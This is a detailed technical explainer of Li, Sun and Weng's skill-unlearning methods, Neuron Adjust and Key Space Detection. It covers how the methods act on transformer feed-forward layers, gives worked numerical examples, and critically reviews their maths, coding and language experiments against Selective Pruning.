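# Skill unlearning in language models by Li, Sun and Weng: Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection

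## What skill unlearning is and which parts of the model it acts on

Skill unlearning is the attempt to make a language model lose one ability, such as writing Python or solving school maths problems, while it keeps its other abilities. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, NAACL 2025) proposes two ways of doing this without further training. Neuron Adjust changes some of the values inside the model while it produces an answer. Key Space Detection checks those values and stops the answer when they look typical of the unwanted skill.

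Most earlier methods fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, which takes more computation as models grow. Some instead delete parts of the model, which can unintentionally damage other abilities. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid both problems. They also hoped to learn something about when and how a model uses a particular skill.

### Forgetting a skill and forgetting data

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular pieces of data, rather than skills. European data-protection law soon gave the idea a practical use, because a person may demand the deletion of their data after a company has trained a model on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this task "untraining". Its target is $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that the company would have got by running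 the training procedure $A$ from scratch on the full training data $D$ without the part to forget, $S$.

A model that meets this standard may still do well on the forgotten examples. If you remove a thousand Python programs from a training set that holds millions, the retrained model will write Python about as well as before, because it learned from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore reserve the term "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. The target is then a model that never saw any instance of the behaviour, including instances outside the forget set.

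Li and colleagues target the model's behaviour. Their forget set is a dataset representing the skill to be removed, and their retain set represents a skill to be kept. They judge success by test scores, without comparing the result to a retrained model. Removing a skill is harder than removing data, according to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), which found unlearning promising for deleting data but subject to basic limits as a way of controlling capabilities. The term is also disputed, since *Position* (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that match retraining without the data.

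### Inside a feed-forward layer

Both methods act on the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

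The layer receives a list of numbers $z$ that represents the current token in its context. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length:

$$\mathrm{FFL}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,z)$$

$W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are tables of numbers that the model learned in training. A neuron is one position in the longer list. Its value before $\sigma$ is its pre-activation, and its value after $\sigma$ is its activation. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, each layer expanded 1,024 numbers into 4,096 neurons.

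Suppose a layer has three neurons, its input is $z = (1, 2)$, and the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ are $(2, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Multiplying each row by $z$ gives the pre-activations $4$, $-1$ and $1$. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, the result is $(4, 0, 1)$. This list is the key vector, and the space of all such lists, which is three-dimensional here, is the key space. $W_{\text{down}}$ gives each neuron a fixed contribution to the output, say $(1, 0)$, $(5, 5)$ and $(0, 2)$. The layer multiplies each contribution by the neuron's entry in the key vector and adds the results. The second neuron adds nothing because its entry is zero, so the output is $4 \times (1,0) + 0 \times (5,5) + 1 \times (0,2) = (4, 2)$.

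Newer models mostly use a gated version:

$$\mathrm{FFL}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,z) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,z\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means the layer multiplies two lists entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this form of the layer. It spread because it raised performance, for reasons that *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes as poorly understood. In the toy layer, if $W_{\text{gate}}$ has the rows used above, the gate side is again $(4, 0, 1)$ after ReLU. If a separate $W_{\text{up}}$ produces $(0.5, 3, -2)$, the key vector is $(2, 0, -2)$. For gated layers, Li and colleagues count $W_{\text{gate}}z$ as the pre-activation. Changing a pre-activation changes how far the gate opens but not the number coming from $W_{\text{up}}$. Neuron Adjust works on pre-activations one neuron at a time, while Key Space Detection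 works on the whole key vector.

The term "key" has two uses. Geva and colleagues treat the layer as a memory in which each row of $W_{\text{up}}$ is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and each neuron's contribution to the output is the value stored under that key. These keys are weights, so they are fixed once training ends. Li and colleagues use "key" for the activations, which differ from token to token, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does the same.

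### Why deleting neurons is risky

Most neurons seem to serve more than one skill, so removing a skill probably takes more than finding its neurons and switching them off. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

The strongest activations also account for only a small part of a neuron's effect. Tuomas Oikarinen and Weng studied this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a year before the skill paper. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, one at a time and measured how its predictions changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron had its highest values on pictures of snow and skiing and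 somewhat lower values on dog-like animals, so anyone who looked only at the top images would have missed the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. For this neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

Li and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to delete neurons. It is only suggestive for language models, because all the networks in it process images. The descriptions averaged more than four concepts per neuron in ResNet-50 but fewer than two in both transformers, where neurons tended to be either easy or nearly impossible to interpret. The count by Geva and colleagues is more direct evidence because it comes from a language model.

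Setting a neuron to zero disturbs everything it takes part in, and a few neurons matter to practically everything. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the most damaging neurons and found that masking a handful of them could destroy a model's general command of language, suddenly rather than gradually. A method that picks neurons for their part in one skill would hit these only by accident, as happens with the next method.

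### Selective Pruning

Li and colleagues used Selective Pruning, a deletion method, as their baseline for the maths and coding tests. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) developed it for safety reasons in *Dissecting Language Models*, arguing that removing high-risk skills from a model could be a precaution against both misuse and a model whose goals differ from its user's. They tested it on coding because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and little danger in a laboratory, and they expected the method to work on harmful skills such as manipulation too.

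The method starts from the observation that most neurons sit near zero most of the time. A neuron that often departs from zero on some dataset is therefore presumably doing something there. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four measures of this: how often the activation is positive, its average absolute size, its root mean square and its standard deviation. They settled on the average absolute size as the most reliable. For neuron $n$ with activation $a_n(d)$ on data point $d$, the importance to a dataset $D$ is

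$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |a_n(d)|$$

and the neuron's score compares its importance to the two datasets:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the three toy neurons have average absolute activations of 4, 3 and 0.5 on code and 1, 3 and 2 on ordinary text, their scores are about 4, 1 and 0.25, so the first neuron is deleted first. The second is nearly as active on code, but its activation on ordinary text is just as high. Deleting the first neuron also removes its contribution to ordinary text, a loss that the score keeps small relative to the gain but cannot eliminate.

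Pochinkov and Schoots delete a neuron by setting the weights and biases that lead into and out of it to zero. This changes the stored model, which neither of Li and colleagues' two methods does. In their main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated all the scores after each step, partly because other parts of a network can take over the function of a deleted part.

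They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly. The code came from GitHub, and the general text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection from which they filtered out most of the code. On OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, reducing accuracy on code by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When they stopped at a 5% loss on general text, accuracy on code fell by only around 35%. The method is clearly selective, but the loss on general text is high if the aim is to remove a skill and keep a useful model. Similar skills were harder to separate, and removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text.

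Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning feed-forward neurons with pruning attention neurons. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons reduced accuracy on code by up to 59.6 points more than accuracy on general text, while pruning attention neurons produced a gap of up to 28.4 points. In Pythia-1.4B the two gaps were almost equal. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, makes feed-forward neurons more specialised, since OPT was trained with it and Pythia was not. They also supposed that pruning was more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not measure how much retraining would restore it.

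Pruning can also accidentally break the whole model. To make Llama 2 7B produce less toxic text, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After they pruned the same amount again, the knowledge score fell to 0% and the model produced garbled text. They blamed the loss of some "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, because the model didn't collapse when they pruned attention neurons alone. Selective Pruning failed in a similar way in the 2025 tests, where models produced nonsense after it was used to try to remove their coding skill.

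### Datasets, models and scores

Li and colleagues used public datasets to test maths and Python skills. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks in Python. MBPP+ tests the same programming ability with 35 times as many test cases, which makes it harder for a faulty program to pass. In the main tests, they tried to remove one of the two skills while keeping the other. This was hard because maths and code seem to use some of the same neurons, and *Reveal and Release* (2025) later used the same pairing for that reason. The statistics for the methods come from the training portions of GSM8K and MBPP, and the scores come from the separate test portions.

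The language experiments use MLQA, a dataset in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. It covers English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. Li and colleagues made Llama-3-8b forget one language at a time and tested it on the other six. After every kind of unlearning, they also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

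The maths and coding tests used Gemma-2b from Google and Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b from Meta. The number before the "b" in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are only weak direct evidence of how the methods would perform on a current frontier model.

Most results are relative drops, meaning the fall in a score divided by the original score. A model that goes from 50% to 10% has a relative drop of 80%. This allows comparison between models that start at different levels, but the same percentage can mean different things on different tests. Before any unlearning, Llama-3-70b scored 47.5% on GSM8K, 61.1% on MBPP, 51.1% on MBPP+ and 64.9% on MMLU. An 80% drop on GSM8K would leave it at 9.5%, which is close to no skill at all. MMLU questions have four options,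 so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, a relative drop of only about 60%. A 10% drop on MMLU is therefore more serious than it sounds, because the model loses 6.5 of the roughly 40 points that separate it from guessing.

Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. An average would have been more informative, particularly for Neuron Adjust, which makes random choices while the model runs. Their figures are better read as the results of a good run than as what a user should expect from a single attempt.

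## Neuron Adjust: changing neuron values while the model runs

Selective Pruning removes a neuron for every input, even when the model isn't using the unwanted skill. Neuron Adjust keeps the neuron and changes its value only when that value looks more typical of the forget set than of the retain set.

Li and colleagues motivate the method with a small case study on Gemma-2b-it, the version of Gemma-2b that Google trained to follow instructions. They ran the maths and coding datasets through the model, recorded each neuron's pre-activation on every token, and asked GPT-4 to sort the tokens into categories. The two neurons they present, one in the first layer and one in the last, had high values on programming keywords, operators and other syntax, and tokens with parentheses. They also had positive values on numbers, so deleting these neurons to remove coding could damage maths as well.

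The case study covers only two of Gemma-2b's about 295,000 feed-forward neurons, which is too few to show how common this overlap is. It also shows only when those neurons are active. Li and colleagues did not switch them off to see what the model could no longer do.

### Choosing the neurons

In a one-time preparation step, Li and colleagues run both datasets through the model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's pre-activation on each dataset. They assume that the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean and standard deviation fully define this curve, so each neuron needs only four stored numbers: $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ for the forget set, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the retain set. On Llama-3-8b, setting up the methods took less than 15 minutes with a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

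Neuron Adjust acts on only a small share of the neurons. Li and colleagues rank them by $\mu_f - \mu_r$ and take the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% for maths and code, and 5% for languages. In Gemma-2b, 3% is about 8,800 neurons.

This ranking is crude because it leaves out neurons whose values fall when the model uses the unwanted skill, and it doesn't account for spread. Suppose one neuron has means that are 1 apart and standard deviations of 5, while another has means that are 0.5 apart and standard deviations of 0.1. The first ranks higher, even though its two distributions overlap almost completely and the second's hardly overlap.

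### Changing a value

While the model runs, the method checks every selected neuron at every token. It takes the pre-activation $v$ and calculates how likely that value is under each of the neuron's two bell curves:

$$p_f = \frac{1}{\sigma_f\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(v-\mu_f)^2/2\sigma_f^2}, \qquad p_r = \frac{1}{\sigma_r\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(v-\mu_r)^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

If $p_r$ is at least as large as $p_f$, the value stays as it is. Otherwise the method replaces it with probability

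$$\alpha = \frac{p_f}{p_r + p_f}$$

and leaves it alone the rest of the time. Since $p_f$ is the larger number whenever this step applies, $\alpha$ is always above one half. Li and colleagues build the replacement in two steps. The first measures how many standard deviations $v$ lies above the forget mean, and finds the point $s$ that lies equally far above the retain mean:

$$s = \mu_r + \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

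The second step subtracts $s$ from $2\mu_r$, which reflects it to the other side of the retain mean:

$$v_{\text{adjust}} = 2\mu_r - s = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Take a neuron with $\mu_f = 1$, $\mu_r = 0$ and both standard deviations equal to 1. If its pre-activation is 1.5, then $p_f$ is about 0.352 and $p_r$ about 0.130, so $\alpha$ is 0.73. The value lies half a standard deviation above the forget mean, and its replacement lies half a standard deviation below the retain mean, at −0.5. The neuron therefore takes the value −0.5 with probability 0.73 and otherwise keeps 1.5. Other starting values give the following results:

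| Original value | Probability of replacement | Shifted value before reflection | Final replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.92 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The last row shows why the method includes the reflection. Without it, a value of 3 would become 2, which is still more typical of the forget set than of the retain set. The reflection moves the values that point most strongly to the unwanted skill furthest in the opposite direction, which Li and colleagues call an "adaptive penalty".

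The paper's prose and pseudocode differ slightly on what is random. In the prose, the method always shifts a suspect value towards the retain distribution, and only the choice to reflect it as well seems to be random. The 1.5 in the example would then become either 0.5 or −0.5. In the pseudocode, it is random whether the value changes at all, so 1.5 can stay unchanged. The pseudocode is probably more accurate, because Li and colleagues also describe the shift itself as probabilistic on their project page.

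Adjusting a neuron can have nearly the same effect on the layer as deleting it. With ReLU, a neuron at −0.5 contributes nothing at that token. The Llama models use a smoother function, SiLU, which turns 1.5 into 1.23 and −0.5 into −0.19, so the adjustment nearly closes the gate and leaves a small contribution of the opposite sign. Unlike a pruned neuron, an adjusted one works normally again as soon as its value looks typical of the retain set.

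### Results on maths and code

Li and colleagues found that adjusting a larger share of the neurons made the models forget more of the unwanted skill. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, hardly changed. Scores on the MBPP coding problems, which tested the retained skill, fell slightly.

The size of the effect is less clear. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues say both methods caused a relative drop of more than 80% on the forgotten skill and less than 10% on general knowledge and other skills. In the abstract, they make a narrower and safer claim, giving those figures only for Key Space Detection and only for "most unlearning tasks".

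Selective Pruning, the baseline, worked well for removing maths while keeping coding. But when Li and colleagues used it to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even after losing just 0.01% of their neurons (about 30 in a model the size of Gemma-2b). Neuron Adjust did better in this case.

Li and colleagues suggest that pruning failed because maths and code share neurons. That can only be part of the explanation, because a neuron that is equally active on both datasets gets a middling score and should not be among the first pruned. The amount of pruning does not explain the failure. Pochinkov and Schoots removed a share of feed-forward neurons 50 times as large from Llama 2 7B to reduce toxicity, and the model's MMLU score barely changed.

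The choice of retain set may have mattered more. In their main coding experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots compared code with a broad collection of general text, which protects neurons the model needs for ordinary language. Li and colleagues compared code with school maths problems, so a neuron essential for general language but mostly inactive on those problems could rank high enough to be deleted. Neuron Adjust used the same narrow retain set without breaking the models, which counts in its favour, but the comparison does not show that pruning would have failed with a broader one.

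### Results on languages

For the language tests, Li and colleagues used the reading passages of one language in MLQA as the forget set and adjusted 5% of the neurons (about 23,000) in Llama-3-8b. The model could forget English, Spanish or Hindi without much harm to the other languages. When it forgot German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, its performance in at least one other language also fell significantly. MMLU scores fell by less than 5% in every case.

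Li and colleagues think the model may use a shared set of neuron values for the four difficult languages. If so, the sharing does not obviously follow language family or script. Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic belong to three different families, and German is closely related to English, which the model could forget selectively.

Other work makes it plausible that languages share some parts of a model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to make models forget facts in seven variants of language and script. They found some directions in the models' weights that the languages shared and others specific to one language. Removing the shared directions harmed every language, while removing language-specific ones selectively affected one. They studied facts and changed weights, so the result does not apply directly to Neuron Adjust,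 but it suggests that the method might have separated the four languages better if it had chosen its neurons differently.

A lower score in a language can also have more than one cause. Xie, Kim and colleagues changed the values of neurons associated with particular languages to control which language a model answered in, in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* The changes affected the meaning of the answers as well as their language, and it was hard to control one without the other. If a model fails German questions after Neuron Adjust, the MLQA score alone can't show whether it has stopped understanding German or understands the passage but answers badly or in the wrong language.

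### How well the assumptions hold

Neuron Adjust relies on the bell curve to decide which values to change. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that neuron values roughly follow one. The study sorted texts by topic or emotion and measured how neuron values were distributed within each group. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distributions were nearly symmetrical. On a fairly lenient test, which allowed a gap of up to 10% from a perfect bell curve, 91% of neurons passed on one dataset and more than 99% on each of the other four.

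The fit was worse at the extremes. Kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is 3 for a normal distribution and averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 in these tests. Haider and colleagues measured the numbers that pass between layers, whereas Neuron Adjust uses pre-activations inside the feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues pool the values from all tokens, and their case study suggests that a single bell curve would describe some neurons poorly. If a neuron is high on parentheses and low on most other tokens, its values may form two peaks.

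Haider and colleagues also tested acting on particular values instead of whole neurons. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B unable to recognise one news topic at a time, either by always setting selected neurons to zero or by doing so only when a neuron's value fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for that topic. Accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 percentage points with both methods. Zeroing only the values in that range did less damage to the other topics, but accuracy on them still fell by 48 points, compared with 66 when the neurons were always zeroed.

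The model's MMLU score stayed at 53% despite that 48-point loss. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a method has left a model's other abilities intact, and MMLU is the only test of general ability that Li and colleagues used. Neuron Adjust may do especially little damage to MMLU scores, because the test's multiple-choice questions need only one-letter answers. A long answer gives the random changes many more chances to cause an error.

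### Side effects

Neuron Adjust has no category for text that belongs to neither dataset. It compares each neuron value with the forget set and the retain set, and assigns it to whichever fits better. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of two neurons that both average 3 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set, with standard deviations of 1. Suppose a poem produces the values 3 and −4. The pair resembles neither dataset, but the 3 alone is typical of the forget set, so the method changes it to 0 about 99% of the time.

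Some of these changes can switch on a neuron that was off. With $\mu_f = 1$, $\sigma_f = 2$, $\mu_r = 0$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, a value of −3 is far below both means. It is still more likely under the wider forget distribution than under the retain distribution, so the method replaces it with probability 0.86. The reflection then changes it to 2, which is above both means.

The formula for $\alpha$ also gives the two skills equal prior probability, but the unwanted skill may be rare in ordinary use. If it appeared at one token in a hundred and all other tokens resembled the retain set, the value of 1.5 in the worked example would come from the unwanted skill only about 3% of the time, yet Neuron Adjust would still replace it 73% of the time.

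Treating neurons separately can also break up patterns that they form together. For example, two neurons might always have the same value and share the statistics of the worked example. When both are at 1.5, Neuron Adjust keeps or replaces each one independently, so 39% of the time it changes only one and gives the layer a combination of values that neither dataset produced. Key Space Detection avoids this by using all the neurons in a layer together.

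Li and colleagues say they cannot guarantee how Neuron Adjust affects other abilities. In their comparison of unlearning methods, they rate it "Partial" for maintaining a model's overall capability. They describe it as optimised for forgetting a single skill, and they expect skills that depend heavily on each other to need a finer analysis. The method requires one dataset for the skill to forget and another for the skill to keep. They found no efficient automatic way to choose how many neurons to adjust, so a user would have to try several proportions and test the model after each.

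## Key Space Detection: declining to answer when a skill is recognised

Key Space Detection checks the values of all the neurons in one feed-forward layer together, whereas Neuron Adjust evaluates each neuron separately. It doesn't change any neurons. If their values look typical of the unwanted skill, it stops the answer and returns a fixed message.

Key Space Detection can only work if queries that use the same skill produce similar key vectors (the lists of neuron values just before a layer compresses them). Li and colleagues checked this on Llama-3-8b.

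### Maths and code in key space

Li and colleagues ran the training questions from GSM8K and MBPP through the model and recorded the key vector at the last token of each question. Each feed-forward layer in Llama-3-8b has 14,336 neurons, so each question becomes a point in 14,336-dimensional space. They then drew a box around the average maths question, extending $\alpha$ standard deviations either side of the mean along each neuron's axis. The box is therefore wider for neurons that vary more on maths questions. This $\alpha$ sets the size of the box and is unrelated to the probability $\alpha$ in Neuron Adjust. They call the box a hypercube, although its sides differ in length.

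Li, Sun and Weng enlarged the box in the last layer from 0 to 30 standard deviations. At 15, nearly all the maths questions were inside. Between 15 and 20, the box held all the maths questions and no code questions. Beyond 20, it began to include a few code questions.

Fifteen standard deviations is very far from the mean. GSM8K's approximately 7,500 training questions give roughly 100 million neuron values in one layer. If every neuron followed a bell curve, even the most extreme of those values would probably lie within 6 standard deviations. Key vectors evidently contain much more extreme values, and the box has to be wide because one extreme value is enough to put a question outside it.

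The gap between 15 and 20 is good evidence that the last layer distinguishes these two datasets, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes the two skills. GSM8K problems are short stories that end in a question, while MBPP asks for a Python function, so the box might separate them by style. Li and colleagues also counted the same maths questions they had used to draw the box, and new ones may fall inside it less often.

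Li, Sun and Weng also compared layers using the smallest box that enclosed all the questions of each type. These boxes shrank in deeper layers, while the distance between the average maths vector and the average code vector gradually grew, with high peaks in the first and last layers. Both trends suggest that the two groups separate more clearly with depth. The change in volume exaggerates how much the boxes shrank, because volume is the product of 14,336 side lengths. Shortening every side by 1% would divide the volume by more than $10^{62}$.

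In most layers, the two average vectors were also roughly at right angles, but maths and code could still share neurons. For example, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, and each has nonzero values for both neurons.

### How the method decides

To set up the method, a user runs the forget set through the model and stores the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each neuron $i$ in the key vector. Unlike Neuron Adjust, this step needs no retain set. The user then chooses $\alpha$.

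At each step of generating an answer, the method checks the current key vector $v$ before adding the next token. The pseudocode would work for any layer, but Li and colleagues describe checking only the last one. If $v$ is outside the box, the model adds the token and continues. If $v$ is inside, the method discards everything written so far, returns "Your query is not valid." and stops. *Position* treats this kind of refusal as different from unlearning.

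A vector is inside the box when every neuron is less than $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean. That is the same as asking whether the largest deviation is below $\alpha$:

$$\max_i \frac{|v_i-\mu_i|}{\sigma_i} < \alpha$$

Suppose a layer has three neurons and $\alpha$ is 3. The table shows two queries, with each neuron's distance from its mean in standard deviations (SD).

| Neuron | Mean | SD | Box | Query A | Distance of A | Query B | Distance of B |
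|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 to 2 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The method blocks query A because its largest deviation from the forget set's average is 2 standard deviations. Query B matches the average exactly on two neurons, but the model answers it because it is 4 standard deviations away on neuron 2. B is closer than A to the centre of the box in ordinary distance (0.8 compared with about 1.8), but neuron 2 varies so little on the forget set that even a small difference there counts as unusual.

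Something similar probably explains how such a wide box can exclude code. Some neurons may stay almost constant on maths questions but change noticeably on code. If a neuron has a standard deviation of 0.01 on maths, a change of only 0.2 puts it 20 standard deviations from its mean. The test would then recognise maths partly by the absence of activity that other text produces.

The box may fit some generation steps better than others. In the clustering study, Li and colleagues used only the last token of each question, just before the answer begins. If they built the method's boxes the same way, later checks compare tokens from a half-written answer with statistics from the ends of questions. Most of the useful detection would then happen at the first check, and the results of later checks would be harder to predict.

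### Results on maths and code

Across the four models in the maths and coding tests, Key Space Detection removed the most of the targeted skill, with negligible effects on MMLU and on the skill to be kept. This method produced the paper's headline results, a performance drop of over 80% on the forgotten skill and under 10% elsewhere on most tasks. It also removed coding skill without making the models produce nonsense, as Selective Pruning did.

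They published exact scores for a test in which Llama-3-70b had to forget maths and coding at the same time:

| Test | Original score | Score with Key Space Detection | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 47.5% | 8.1% | 83% |
| MBPP (coding) | 61.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 51.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% | 0.2% |

The method either blocks an answer or leaves it unchanged, so the remaining score comes entirely from questions it failed to block, which the model answers as well as it did before. If those maths questions were of typical difficulty, the model would have answered 47.5% of them correctly. A score of 8.1% would then mean that about 17% of the maths questions got through, compared with fewer than 1% of the coding questions.

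The MMLU result is impressive but a little suspicious. About 850 of the exam's 14,000 questions are on mathematics, from elementary arithmetic to abstract algebra. If the model normally answers half of them correctly, blocking them all would have lowered its score by about 3 percentage points, but the score fell by only 0.1. If the test counted refusals as wrong answers, the method must have let most of these questions through.

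The box therefore seems to cover something narrower than mathematical ability, such as school word problems that call for a worked solution. MMLU questions look quite different because they come with answer options and, in these tests, five solved examples. This narrowness helps keep the MMLU score high, but it also means a low GSM8K score does not show that the method has blocked maths in general. A test on word problems from another dataset, or on GSM8K problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions, would have helped show how far the effect extends.

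### Results on languages

Language comprehension was harder to isolate. On their project page, Li and colleagues report a relative drop of over 60% in the forgotten language and under 12% in the others, though these figures again apply to most of the seven languages, not all. Key Space Detection still preserved the other languages better than Neuron Adjust did, and MMLU scores fell by less than 5%.

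One possible reason for the weaker result is that the forget set differed from the test prompts. Li and colleagues used the MLQA reading passages as the forget set, but in the test the model also had to answer a question about each passage. The end of a passage and the end of a question may produce different key vectors. A box drawn around the passage vectors could then miss many of the question vectors, and enlarging it would bring in more text from other languages.

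### Cost and multiple skills

Set-up requires one pass through the model for each example in the forget set, and took under 15 minutes on Llama-3-8b. The check then compares 14,336 values with their limits at each step. This adds negligible computation to the roughly 8 billion multiplications the model needs to produce a token.

Key Space Detection stores one box for each skill to be forgotten. It blocks the answer if the key vector falls inside any box, so the amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of forgotten skills. Adding a box does not alter the existing ones, and the order in which boxes are added does not matter. This is an advantage over Neuron Adjust, which would have to reconcile different replacement values if two skills involved the same neuron.

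False alarms can accumulate, however, because each new box may catch some unrelated queries that the others missed. The Llama-3-70b test provides little evidence about this because it used only two boxes, and MMLU was the only measure of what the model kept, since maths and coding were both skills to forget.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, tested a longer series of requests with another method that acts only while the model runs. They made Llama models forget ten groups of authors, one after another, from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The combined score for forgetting and retention stayed constant to two decimal places, at 0.62 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for the 3-billion one. By the tenth request, the score had fallen to zero for half of the 16 combinations of weight-editing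 method and model size. This is encouraging for methods that store each request outside the weights, but the groups covered similar topics, and ten unrelated skills would be a harder test.

### Why it preserves more than Neuron Adjust

Neuron Adjust can change a selected neuron's value when that value alone looks typical of the forget set, whereas Key Space Detection declines to answer only when every neuron in the layer is within its range. Suppose a user selects 1.5% of the neurons in Llama-3-8b, or about 6,900, and at each token of some unrelated text, 10% of them (about 690) have values that look typical of the forget set. Neuron Adjust would then change more than half of those 690 values at every token. Key Space Detection would leave all neuron values unchanged and let the model answer as long as at least one neuron in the last layer was outside its range.

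In the earlier two-neuron example, Neuron Adjust would probably change the poem's value of 3. But the poem's other value, −4, is 7 standard deviations from the forget set's mean of 3, so the poem is outside any box with $\alpha$ below 7. With $\alpha$ at 15, the box would run from −12 to 18 on both axes and include the poem. Key Space Detection has an advantage in a real model because there are thousands of neurons, and an out-of-range value on any one of them puts unrelated text outside the box.

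Turani and colleagues provide independent evidence that acting selectively matters. Their method uses a small separate language model to compare each query with the topics to be forgotten, and steers the main model's activations only if the two are similar enough. This kept the score for retained knowledge within 0.01 of the original in all their main tests, but the score fell to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model when they steered on every query. The selective version acted on 86% of questions about forgotten authors and only 1% of unrelated inputs.

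They also replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse, and the model retained just as much, so the benefit came from choosing when to act. Their selection step uses the meaning of the query rather than key vectors. The result therefore supports selective methods in general but doesn't show that a box is a good way to select.

Li and colleagues' comparison of their two methods is somewhat uneven. In the maths and coding tests, they tried Neuron Adjust at three fixed proportions, then chose $\alpha$ so that Key Space Detection would match or beat Neuron Adjust's best forgetting score. Key Space Detection's higher forgetting scores are partly a result of that choice. The more informative finding is that it preserved more of the model's other abilities while removing at least as much of the target skill.

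If Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by looking at the test scores, they tuned the method on the same questions they used to judge it. A fairer comparison would use settings chosen on separate data for both methods and show how much each retains at several levels of forgetting. On the other hand, reporting the best of three runs probably favours Neuron Adjust, because Key Space Detection makes no random choices of its own.

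### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues write that the method "is guaranteed to have no negative effect on out-of-hypercube queries". This guarantee, which has no counterpart in Neuron Adjust, holds because the method never changes the model's weights or neuron values. If the key vector stays outside the box at every step, the answer is exactly what the original model would have produced.

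The guarantee does not limit how many harmless queries fall inside the box. Key Space Detection withholds the whole answer to those queries, whereas Neuron Adjust might only have made it somewhat worse. For example, if a user asks for a long report on household budgets and the key vector enters the maths box during one simple calculation, the method discards the entire report and tells the user that the query is not valid.

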